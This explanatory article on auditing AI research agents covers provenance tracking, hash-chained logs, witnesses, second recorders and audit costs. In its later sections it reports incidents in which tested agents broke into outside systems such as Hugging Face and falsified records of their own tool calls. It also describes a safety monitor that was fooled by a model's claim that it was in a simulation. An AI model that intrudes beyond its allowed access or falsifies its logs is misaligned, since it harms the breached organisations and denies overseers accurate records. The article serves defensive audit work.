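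The usual rule for combining labels gives a new item the strictest label of anything that might have influenced it. Everything in a language model's prompt might influence its output, so once the memo is in the prompt, every later search, note and sentence receives the memo's label, even a sentence giving the manufacturer's address. Security researchers call this label creep. By the end of the run, most of the report would be marked as tainted, and the analyst would learn little except that the agent had opened the memo at some point.

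FIDES limits the spread by keeping some tool results out of the main model's prompt and giving the model only a name for each hidden result, which it can pass to another tool. This works well when an agent has to forward an attachment, because it can do that without reading the attachment. A research agent usually has to read a page to decide what to do next, so hiding all its sources would stop the research. Hiding only the suspicious ones is more practical. For example, if the agent reached a document with a password the user hadn't supplied, the harness could hold the document back until a person approved it.

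More selective tracking can miss real influence. Software that labelled only text copied from the memo would catch a search for "30 June" but miss one for "end of the second quarter", which is the same date. According to Wang and colleagues, a system called NeuroTaint tries to follow influence through summaries and inferences by analysing the run after it has finished. The links it finds are still inferred, and it had been published only as a preprint when the survey appeared.

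An agent also has to keep the labels when it saves notes for later sessions. Suppose it stores "plant closes 30 June" in its long-term memory and uses the note a month later for another client. The new run's log would begin with the note and contain no link to the memo. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each note with its source, the time, and a record of how the agent changed the original. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully supported checking a stored note against its evidence. The systems that did track influence monitored the agent from outside and didn't keep that information after the session ended.

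### What the reader sees

Few analysts will want to examine a graph with hundreds of links. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which starts from the individual claims in a report. It connects each claim to specific source excerpts through the intermediate reasoning steps. A link can show that one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. Supporting links have a strength between 0 and 1. A reader who clicked on the closing date could go straight to the right passage in the filing.

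The proposal includes four measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

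In one case from an evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist, the system tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and its paper still claimed better efficiency. The evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened. With a link from the claim to the computing figures, they would have found the contradiction much sooner.

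Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with one constructed example, which has three claims and four sources, but haven't tested them on real products. In the example, an ordinary system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while a system with visible reasoning scores 1 on all three. They explain the 0.25 inconsistently. In the main text they say that one claim in four is traceable, although there are only three claims, but in a caption they say that one citation in four is valid, which matches the formula.

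Contradiction transparency may be the hardest to measure accurately, because it requires a full list of the conflicts, including any that the agent missed or left out. For audit effort, the proposal requires that checking a report take much less effort than producing it. If an agent writes a report with 40 claims in ten minutes and an expert needs two minutes to check each claim, checking takes 80 minutes. Almost no report could pass if checking time were compared with the agent's time, so it makes more sense to compare it with the time a person would have needed to do the research.

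The sentence about the plant could score perfectly on the first two measures and take an expert about a minute to check. A "prerequisite" link could connect the memo to the search, but leaving the link out wouldn't lower any score, because the filing alone gives the claim a complete path.

A display could fix this fairly simply by ending the report with a list of relevant documents that the agent had but left out of its answer. Wang and colleagues call such evidence "omitted". The display could also add a short warning to the entry for the filing, such as "Found after opening a document behind a login. Influence not tested."

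### Testing the whole chain

Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 existing benchmarks and found none that tests the complete chain, from evidence through tools and memory to the final answer. Most kinds were strong in the area they were built for, such as citations, tool use or attacks on agents, but none was strong on the links between steps or on using those links to repair a failed run. The team may have missed some benchmarks because it searched by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent second person checked its ratings.

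Provenance systems are hard to benchmark because the correct answers are hard to get. To measure how complete a log is, testers need a second recorder that misses nothing. To measure how many of the real influences the log includes, they have to replay the run once for each possible influence. Checking the order of events is easier, because testers can tell from the record alone if an agent used a document after something had invalidated it.

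The correctness of the links is the hardest thing to test, because experts may draw different graphs of the same run. Wang and colleagues note that experts may disagree on whether an observation or an earlier plan prompted a step, as in the dispute over the archive search. Testers could accept any of several reasonable graphs, give more weight to links that more experts agree on, or keep only the links that replays show to be necessary for the final output. The last option would settle many disagreements, but if the agent could have produced the same report without the memo, a record that left the memo out could still get full marks.

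## Can the record itself be trusted?

Acquisition records, lineage graphs and replays all depend on the harness's log, so they are unreliable if the log is false. In the plant example, several parties might prefer a log that doesn't mention the memo, and protecting the log from each of them requires a different safeguard.

| Party | Why it might prefer a different record | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
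| The agent | Training may have rewarded it for leaving out questionable sources | Software that the agent can't alter writes the log |
| The operator, here the analyst's firm | The manufacturer could sue it over the login | Somebody outside the firm holds a fingerprint of the log |
| The vendor that built the agent | A fault in its harness could cost it customers | A second recorder that the vendor doesn't control |
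| An outside attacker | The log shows how the attacker got in | Copies and signing keys on a different machine |

With a hosted product, the vendor usually runs the harness and keeps the log. The analyst's firm may then be unable to change the log, and an auditor has more reason to check on the vendor.

### A chain of three entries

Whoever holds the signing key can still delete a signed entry or sign a replacement. A hash chain makes these changes easier to detect by including each entry's hash in the next entry. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to timestamp documents.

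SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the time as a four-digit number, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo downloaded, 10:04 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 1004 = 1004 | 04 |
| Archive searched, 10:06 | 04 | 7 × 4 + 1006 = 1034 | 34 |
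| Filing downloaded, 10:07 | 34 | 7 × 34 + 1007 = 1245 | 45 |

Suppose somebody changes the memo's time to 10:08, so that the agent seems to have found the filing first. The first hash should now be 08, but the log still has 04. Correcting that hash isn't enough, because the second entry also contains the old value. The other two hashes would also have to change, to 62 and 41. Anyone who had written down the original last hash, 45, could tell that the log had been changed.

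The toy hash misses some changes, such as from 10:04 to 11:04. A real chain avoids this weakness by applying SHA-256 to the whole entry, not just the time.

### Why a chain needs a witness

If nobody else has the last hash, the firm can rebuild the whole chain. It could delete the memo's entry and recalculate the other two hashes as 06 and 49, and the new chain would pass every check. Removing entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also valid. A verifier therefore needs the last hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

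Halo-record, a free program by Brian Kuan, works this way. Zorz (2026) reports that a developer can add it to an agent with one line of code. The program then writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a hash chain. An outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the last hash, but never receives the entries. In the example, if a witness had stored "3 entries, 45", the rebuilt chain of two entries would fail the check.

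If the firm runs the witness itself, outsiders have no reason to trust the log. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but told Zorz in August 2026 that most users were still engineers and security researchers trying it out.

halo-record's documentation says that a witness is what makes it possible to prove a log complete, which is only partly right. A witness can reveal that entries have disappeared since its last check. It can't reveal an entry that the harness never wrote, or one that somebody removed before the witness first stored a hash covering it.

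### Public logs

A trusted timestamp on the last hash also makes rebuilding the chain harder, since a rebuilt chain can't get an old timestamp. But the firm could keep two versions of the log from the start, each valid on its own, get timestamps for both, and show them to different people.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this kind of fork along with simpler changes. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log. It missed them at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. It also detected none of the forks. The team then grouped the entries and published one hash per group on a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain together. With this addition, the system detected every change and fork.

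Publishing more often costs more but leaves a shorter period exposed. An attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on, and can also change any that the last published hash doesn't cover. The team estimated these costs for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

| Events per published hash | Longest exposed period | Cost on the main Ethereum blockchain | Cost on a cheaper network built on it |
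|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

On the cheaper network, publishing one hash at the end of a research task would cost about a quarter of a cent. Logging typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These are projections from a test network with assumed prices, but they suggest that cost isn't the main obstacle. Readers have to trust that the blockchain will keep running, and the firm still has to keep the log and hand it over, because nobody can recover the entries from a hash.

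An organisation can also run a public log without a blockchain. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reader recalculates the top hash. This takes three neighbouring hashes for a log of eight entries and only 20 for a log of a million.

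The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has generalised this design as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). It published the main specification, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), in June. The specification is mainly for software suppliers, but an agent's operator could use the same steps. The operator would sign a statement containing the latest hash from its log and send it to a transparency service. The service would check the signature, add the statement to an append-only log and return a signed receipt, which anyone could verify later without contacting the service.

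The receipt proves that the firm made the statement and that the service registered it. Readers have to trust the service's signing key, and somebody has to audit the service's log. According to the IETF specification, a registered statement may be false, and a firm may register only some of its statements.

A firm would have to run a transparency service or find one willing to register its statements. Even if the service received only hashes, its operator could probably tell when the firm's agents were busy. The standard is also unfinished. The interface in *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) was still a draft in May. Another draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a common format for hash-chained agent logs, with optional signatures.

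### Hardware attestation

Witnesses and public logs protect entries after the harness has written them, while hardware attestation provides evidence about the software that wrote them. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't easily interfere with. The processor hashes the program running there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then compare the hash with that of a published program.

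Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for an agent's tool calls in such an environment, though they haven't built this. An auditor could then confirm that the gateway was running the published recording software, without relying on the operator's word.

The auditor would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They would also have to trust the published program, because an unmodified copy of a faulty recorder would pass attestation. Attestation of the gateway doesn't show that every request went through it, so the network has to block all other routes. The operator needs suitable hardware, and the vendor has to publish the recorder and every update for outsiders to compare.

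### Proving what a website sent

None of these methods proves that the stock exchange's website sent the filing. During an encrypted visit, the website and the visitor share a secret key. TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains that a visitor could therefore alter a page and calculate a valid checksum for the altered version.

TLSNotary, an open-source tool, deals with this by adding a third party, called a notary, to the connection. The harness and the notary must run the encrypted connection together, but only the harness can read the page. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, which works much like a hash. The harness can later reveal selected parts of the exchange, such as the sentence with the closing date. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how agents could use this method.

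This proves that a particular website sent those words during that connection. The method needs no trust assumptions only when the verifier takes part in the connection, although TLSNotary's older documentation states that it never needs any. A judge who saw the proof a year later would have to trust that the notary and the firm hadn't colluded. TLSNotary (2026) now explains that a proof is "checked by whoever trusts the verifier that witnessed it".

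The method is also slower than an ordinary visit, because the harness and the notary have to exchange many messages and a lot of data. It doesn't work with websites that accept only TLS 1.3, the newest version of web encryption, according to EthSystems' *zk-TLS*. PSE, the research group that develops TLSNotary, plans to release the first production version in the second half of 2026, but its roadmap lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

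For now, a firm would probably use TLSNotary only for a few important pages. The filing wouldn't be one of them, since anyone can look it up in the exchange's archive. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that websites instead sign receipts for what agents do there, but each website would have to cooperate.

### Do agent systems protect their logs?

The lack of tamper protection that Wang and colleagues found in agent logs might only reflect incomplete descriptions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, checked more directly by having a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the harness wrote both the logs and the checksum. A second model also found no framework with an independently checkable record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili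 read the documentation of 11 tracing tools in June 2026 and found no tamper-evident storage there either.

Some recent systems have these protections. Halo-record and Agent Flight Recorder both use hash chains with outside checks. NovaFabric adds a signature, a trusted timestamp and an append-only log to the record of a whole run. It detected all three kinds of tampering in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, but no independent party has tried its verification procedure. Two of the three systems are research prototypes.

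### An unaltered log can still be wrong

All these protections concern integrity, which means that nobody has changed the log since a certain time. An unchanged log can still be incomplete, contain pages with false information, or include pages the agent didn't have permission to open.

A valid signature shows that a record hasn't been altered, but the record can still be incomplete. In NovaFabric's own evaluation, the system captured every model call and tool call that the testers expected, but only about 65% of all the evidence that the test scenarios specified, because it didn't yet record some kinds of event.

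To test whether a hash chain would expose false records, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a programming agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

They also found unintended omissions. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, though nothing in those records looked wrong.

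Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal actions missing from a log. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval, and the log omits it. The two logs are identical, so a check that uses only the log can't confirm the claim in the first history without also confirming it in the second, where it is false. Signatures and outside copies of the last hash don't help, because they would also be identical in both histories.

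A log can also accurately preserve false information. A hash would show that the harness had saved the hobbyist's blog from LaunderBench accurately, and TLSNotary could prove that the blog's website had sent it, but the melting point it gives would still be a guess. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about lineage. If an investigator wrongly concludes that the memo prompted the search, protecting the record will preserve the mistake.

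A record that someone authorised an action needs outside evidence too. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The log shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something in the chat window. Similarly, if the harness automatically recorded that the analyst had authorised the login when the analyst had not, a hash chain would protect the false entry like any other.

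### Comparing independent records

The harness is the best place to start recording because it can log sources that the model never mentions. But SWE-agent's missing calls show that a harness's log can also contain errors, so an auditor needs a second record from another system. A network gateway, through which all the agent's internet traffic has to pass, can provide one.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 records and asked people to look for signs of alteration. Three people read each record, and a majority suspected alteration in 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The best language model flagged about half of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

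The researchers then built a second recorder outside the harness. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. Software compared the two records to find events that the harness had left out and events it had recorded that never happened.

In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, checking each record against a second one detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second record needs to be only slightly larger than the one it checks. The agents were all doing programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, so these rates may not apply to research agents, which do much of their work on outside websites.

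Recording both the model's messages and the agent's actions was important. In a further experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and this false result appeared in the message log. The action log still contained the test program's failure code, which showed that the report was false in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Even simple counts can reveal gaps. Suppose the harness in the plant example logs 80 searches and 34 downloads. The search supplier's bill also shows 80 searches, but the gateway recorded 35 downloads. The extra download might be the memo, or it might be an automatic retry that the harness didn't log. An investigator would have to match the entries by address and time to find out. Matching is useful even when the totals agree, because one missing entry and one duplicate would cancel out.

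In another version of Zhao's case, a company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record doesn't show which of these happened, so Zhao recommends that gateways also record which program sent each message.

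A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can record which websites the agent contacted, but it may not be able to count individual downloads. One that decrypts traffic also handles every password the agent sends, so it needs strong protection.

The second record also has to be independent of the party under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. If the analyst's firm ran both the harness and the gateway, it could change both records. The model provider's records may be better evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their second record exactly.

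With a hosted research product, however, the same company may provide the model, the harness and the gateway. If that company is under suspicion, agreement among the three sets of records would be only weak evidence in its favor. An auditor would need records from outside suppliers or from the websites the agent visited, such as the manufacturer's server log in the plant example.

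## What would an audit cost, and what would it catch?

Software can compare two records of a run quickly, but someone then has to work out what each mismatch means. Two investigations from the summer of 2026 give an idea of how much work an audit might take. Both concerned agents that broke into other organisations' computers during security tests, not research agents. But the investigators, much like an auditor in the plant example, had to find a few important events in a very large log.

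### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

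The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers also received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and often millions of tokens long. They couldn't read that much in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The figure excludes the work of the researchers, OpenAI's staff and outside advisers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings.

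For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were enough, they drew 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

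OpenAI then ran a plain text search for the place where the agents had left their messages and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it chose this way, some of them already in the earlier set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action and believed that agents in the set had written six of the others. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

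The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the date and time. In about 139,000 tests of the method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. In the plant example, the memo and the archive search are two minutes apart, so a 12-second error wouldn't matter, but a nine-hour error would make it impossible to tell which came first.

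An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls. A later search aimed at tampering found at least 96 cases, all of them apparently small experiments. The AI readers made other mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the researchers. The cost of an audit that relies on AI readers therefore includes checking the readers.

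### The incident Anthropic missed

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the end of the month, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

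The review was fast but incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI search to pick out the runs that could have reached the internet, and the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR found the missing runs in August, and that these revealed a fourth incident, from January. Although the figure of 141,006 was large, readers could not tell from it how many runs the review should have covered.

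Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is reassuring, although the company was using its own model to search its own records. METR has an agreement to investigate independently.

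An auditor who trusted the test settings would have skipped every affected run. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this was wrong. The useful evidence was in the transcripts and network logs, which recorded what the agents reached.

### How many random checks are enough?

Auditors often check a random sample when they can't check everything. Suppose one item in 1,000 is tainted, meaning that an agent obtained it in a way it wasn't permitted to use. The chance that n random checks find at least one is:

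P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one tainted item reaches 95% at about 2,995 checks if each check has a 0.001 chance of success. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of tainted items, that chance falls to 0.0008 per check, and the number of checks rises to about 3,744. Dividing 3 by the chance of success on each check gives a quick estimate of these figures.

A sample of this size can show that there is a problem, but it won't find most of the tainted items. If there are 100,000 items and 100 are tainted, 2,995 perfect checks will find about three. At ten minutes each, the checks will take about 500 hours. If tainted items come in groups, for example because one run used the same password ten times, the reviewer can use one discovery to find the rest of its group.

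Random checks are a poor way to find very rare events. In Anthropic's first review, six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. An auditor choosing runs at random would have needed to examine about 55,000, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected run.

Small samples are much better for measuring something common than for finding something rare. METR's 100 messages were more than enough to distinguish a set of agents that produced about 30% of the activity from one that produced nearly all of it. If 99 of 100 random messages come from agents in a set, an auditor can be 95% confident that those agents wrote at least 95% of all the messages. A sample of the same size would have only about a 10% chance of including something that occurs once in 1,000 messages.

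### Why most flags are false

Software can check all 100,000 items instead of a sample. Suppose it recognises 80% of the tainted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True flags: 80% of 100 = 80
- False flags: 1% of 99,900 = 999

Only about 7% of the flags are correct, even though the software classifies about 99% of ordinary items correctly, because ordinary items far outnumber tainted ones. Reviewing all 1,079 flags at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours. That is much more efficient than the random sample, since it could find 80 tainted items in about a third of the time. But a reviewer who sees 12 false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

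A second automatic check can reduce the work. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will leave 64 true flags and about 10 false ones, which a person could review in a day or two. But the two checks together will miss 36 tainted items instead of 20. Their mistakes also may not be independent, because two language models can easily misread a document in the same way.

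Anthropic leaves its standard filters against hacking off during security tests because they are too sensitive. It found that the filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would have blocked legitimate tests too.

### Choosing items by risk

An auditor can get fewer false alarms by concentrating on suspicious items. In the same example, suppose the harness marks 2,000 of the 100,000 items as suspicious because of logins, unfamiliar passwords or confidentiality notices. If 80 of the 100 tainted items are among them, one suspicious item in 25 is tainted. A perfect reviewer would then need about 74 random checks within this group to have a 95% chance of finding a tainted item, compared with 2,995 across all the items.

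This advantage disappears if concealment makes tainted items look ordinary, as when an outside supplier fetches a restricted page for the agent. If tainted items are no more likely than others to look risky, only about two of the 100 will be in the risky group. The table shows what the software would find in each case:

| Items checked | True flags | False flags | Tainted items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
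| All 100,000 | 80 | 999 | 20 |
| 2,000 risky items, including 80 tainted | 64 | 19 | 36 |
| 2,000 risky items, including 2 tainted | About 2 | 20 | About 98 |

In the last case the audit would look efficient because it would raise few flags and take little work, but it would miss almost everything. A random sample would still include hidden items at the usual rate, but the reviewer would also have to recognise them. If concealment cut the recognition rate from 80% to 8%, the reviewer would need about 37,000 checks instead of 3,744 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

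Both investigations had a version of this problem. OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts because they contained signs of the break-in, and learned how much they left out only from the random sample. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on its most serious incident, in which the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

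Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the same monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. It would be safer to run such a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

In the plant example, the memo would raise a flag but the filing the agent found afterwards would not. A flag on one item should therefore prompt a review of everything the agent did later in the same run. The auditor should also reserve part of the budget for random checks of unflagged items. If those checks keep finding tainted items, the rules for choosing risky ones need changing.

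### The cost of keeping records

An auditor can check only records that were kept, but storing them is cheap. If each run produces 100 megabytes of saved pages and logs, a firm that does 10,000 runs a month and keeps everything for six months will hold about 6,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs about $120 a month.

The harness sends the whole prompt to the model at every step, so it needs to avoid saving the same text repeatedly. In a run of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, complete copies of every prompt would total about 10 million tokens. Saving each addition once, with a list of what each prompt contained, would take about 200,000.

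Deciding how long to keep records is harder. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had nothing left to examine. Lawsuits can come even later, because under the Defend Trade Secrets Act the owner of a trade secret has three years to sue after it discovers the misuse, or should have discovered it.

The analyst's firm may also depend on records held by the model provider, the search supplier and the websites, each of which deletes data on its own schedule. If the provider deleted its copies of model calls after 30 days, the firm would have to compare them with the harness's log within that time. Comparing them soon after each run would be better than waiting for a complaint.

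Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. The flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone looking for it later had to search the raw transcripts. A firm should test its logs regularly, for example by having an agent open a harmless marked page and checking that the visit appears in the log.

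**Personal data.** A complete log contains a copy of nearly everything the agent read, including other companies' secrets and details about people who have never heard of the firm. The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data and lets people demand its deletion in some circumstances, but deleting an entry from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. The harness can avoid this by storing each document elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. Short items such as phone numbers need more protection, because somebody could hash every possible number until one matched. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random string to each such item before hashing it, keeping the string secret, and deleting it along with the item.

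**Lawsuits.** If the manufacturer sued in a US court, it could demand the relevant parts of the log. The firm could face penalties for destroying them once it expected a lawsuit, even if its usual policy was to delete logs after six months. Courts can also order providers to keep logs. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

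Some firms may decide it is safer to keep very few records. But the log might be the firm's best defence, for example if it showed that the analyst had never opened the memo.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging. Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

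None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets new dates:

| Systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
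| Systems intended for use by public authorities | No later than 2 August 2030, even if already on the market |

The plant research would probably fall outside the rules. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and helping judges research facts and law. An agent that looked into applicants' backgrounds might well count as high-risk, but one that looked up a factory's closing date normally wouldn't.

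The Act also leaves much of the log's content open. *Article 12* sets out minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. These fields are close to a small acquisition record. A similar list for research agents would be useful, but firms currently have to write their own.

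The July regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can order operators to keep relevant data, demand access to their systems and appoint independent auditors. Operators that give it false or misleading information can face fines. These powers could help in a serious case, but an order to keep data can't bring back a log that the operator has already deleted.

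### Who should see the records?

Publishing every log would expose passwords, personal data and the memo itself, but if only the operator could see the logs, nobody else could check its account of what happened. The usual compromise is tiered access, which gives each group the records it needs.

| Who | What they would see | What they would not need |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the report | Sources, how the agent reached each one, and warnings about unresolved flags | The memo's text, passwords, other clients' work |
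| Auditors | The full log and saved documents, under a duty of confidentiality | Usable passwords |
| The manufacturer | When and how the agent entered its server, and which files it took | The analyst's client and the rest of the research |

The investigation at OpenAI used a version of this. The researchers saw unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their public report. Their private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations in the public one. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, the public report omitted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but it is better to trust an outside investigator who has seen the evidence than the company under investigation.

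Auditors' access varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal Anthropic document, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For its investigation of the four security incidents, METR has at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to discuss confidential matters with staff. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October. Readers should know what access the auditors had, because a review of a company's summary can't reveal what the summary left out.

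Wide access makes an auditor a target, because attackers would want the logs of several companies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, as the researchers at OpenAI did, and taking away only their notes.

Source owners have a more basic difficulty. They can't ask for records of an intrusion they haven't noticed, so the operator has to contact them. Anthropic did so three days after finding its first incidents. In the plant example, the manufacturer would need to hear quickly that its password was public, since others could be using it too.

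### Is a full audit realistic?

The investigation at OpenAI is good evidence that no firm could review every research report manually. Three experts with $400,000 of computing still had gaps in their data, and they lacked time to read the results of some of their searches. Staff time remains the main limit even for companies with plenty of computing power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them manually.

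But much of the work at OpenAI went into reconstructing facts that a better log would have contained, such as when each action happened and which agent wrote each message. If the links had been recorded, software could have looked these up. The incident was also unusual, with hundreds of agents working together for days. A typical research run is far smaller and should take much less work to check.

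For the plant report, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the saved filing match its hash? | Software |
| Does the gateway show a download that the harness didn't log? | Software |
| Did the agent use a password the user hadn't supplied? | Software |
| Does the filing support the closing date? | A model, with a person checking a sample |
| Did the memo prompt the search for the filing? | A person, with the help of reruns |
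| Was the firm allowed to read the memo? | A lawyer |

If a firm ran 1,000 research tasks a week and flagged 2% of them, a person would have 20 cases to review. At half an hour each, that is ten hours of work, plus a few more for random checks. A firm could afford this, though the hard cases would take much longer than half an hour.

Automatic checks still find only what somebody has thought to look for. The researchers at OpenAI added their search for tampering on the last visit, after finding examples by chance. Recorded links also help little with the last two questions in the table, which may matter most to the manufacturer. With the links, a lawyer can find the memo without reading 800 search results, but still has to decide what the firm may do with it.

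Early checks also take less work than late ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. If the harness in the plant example had paused the run at the login, nobody would have to work out later whether the memo had led to the filing.
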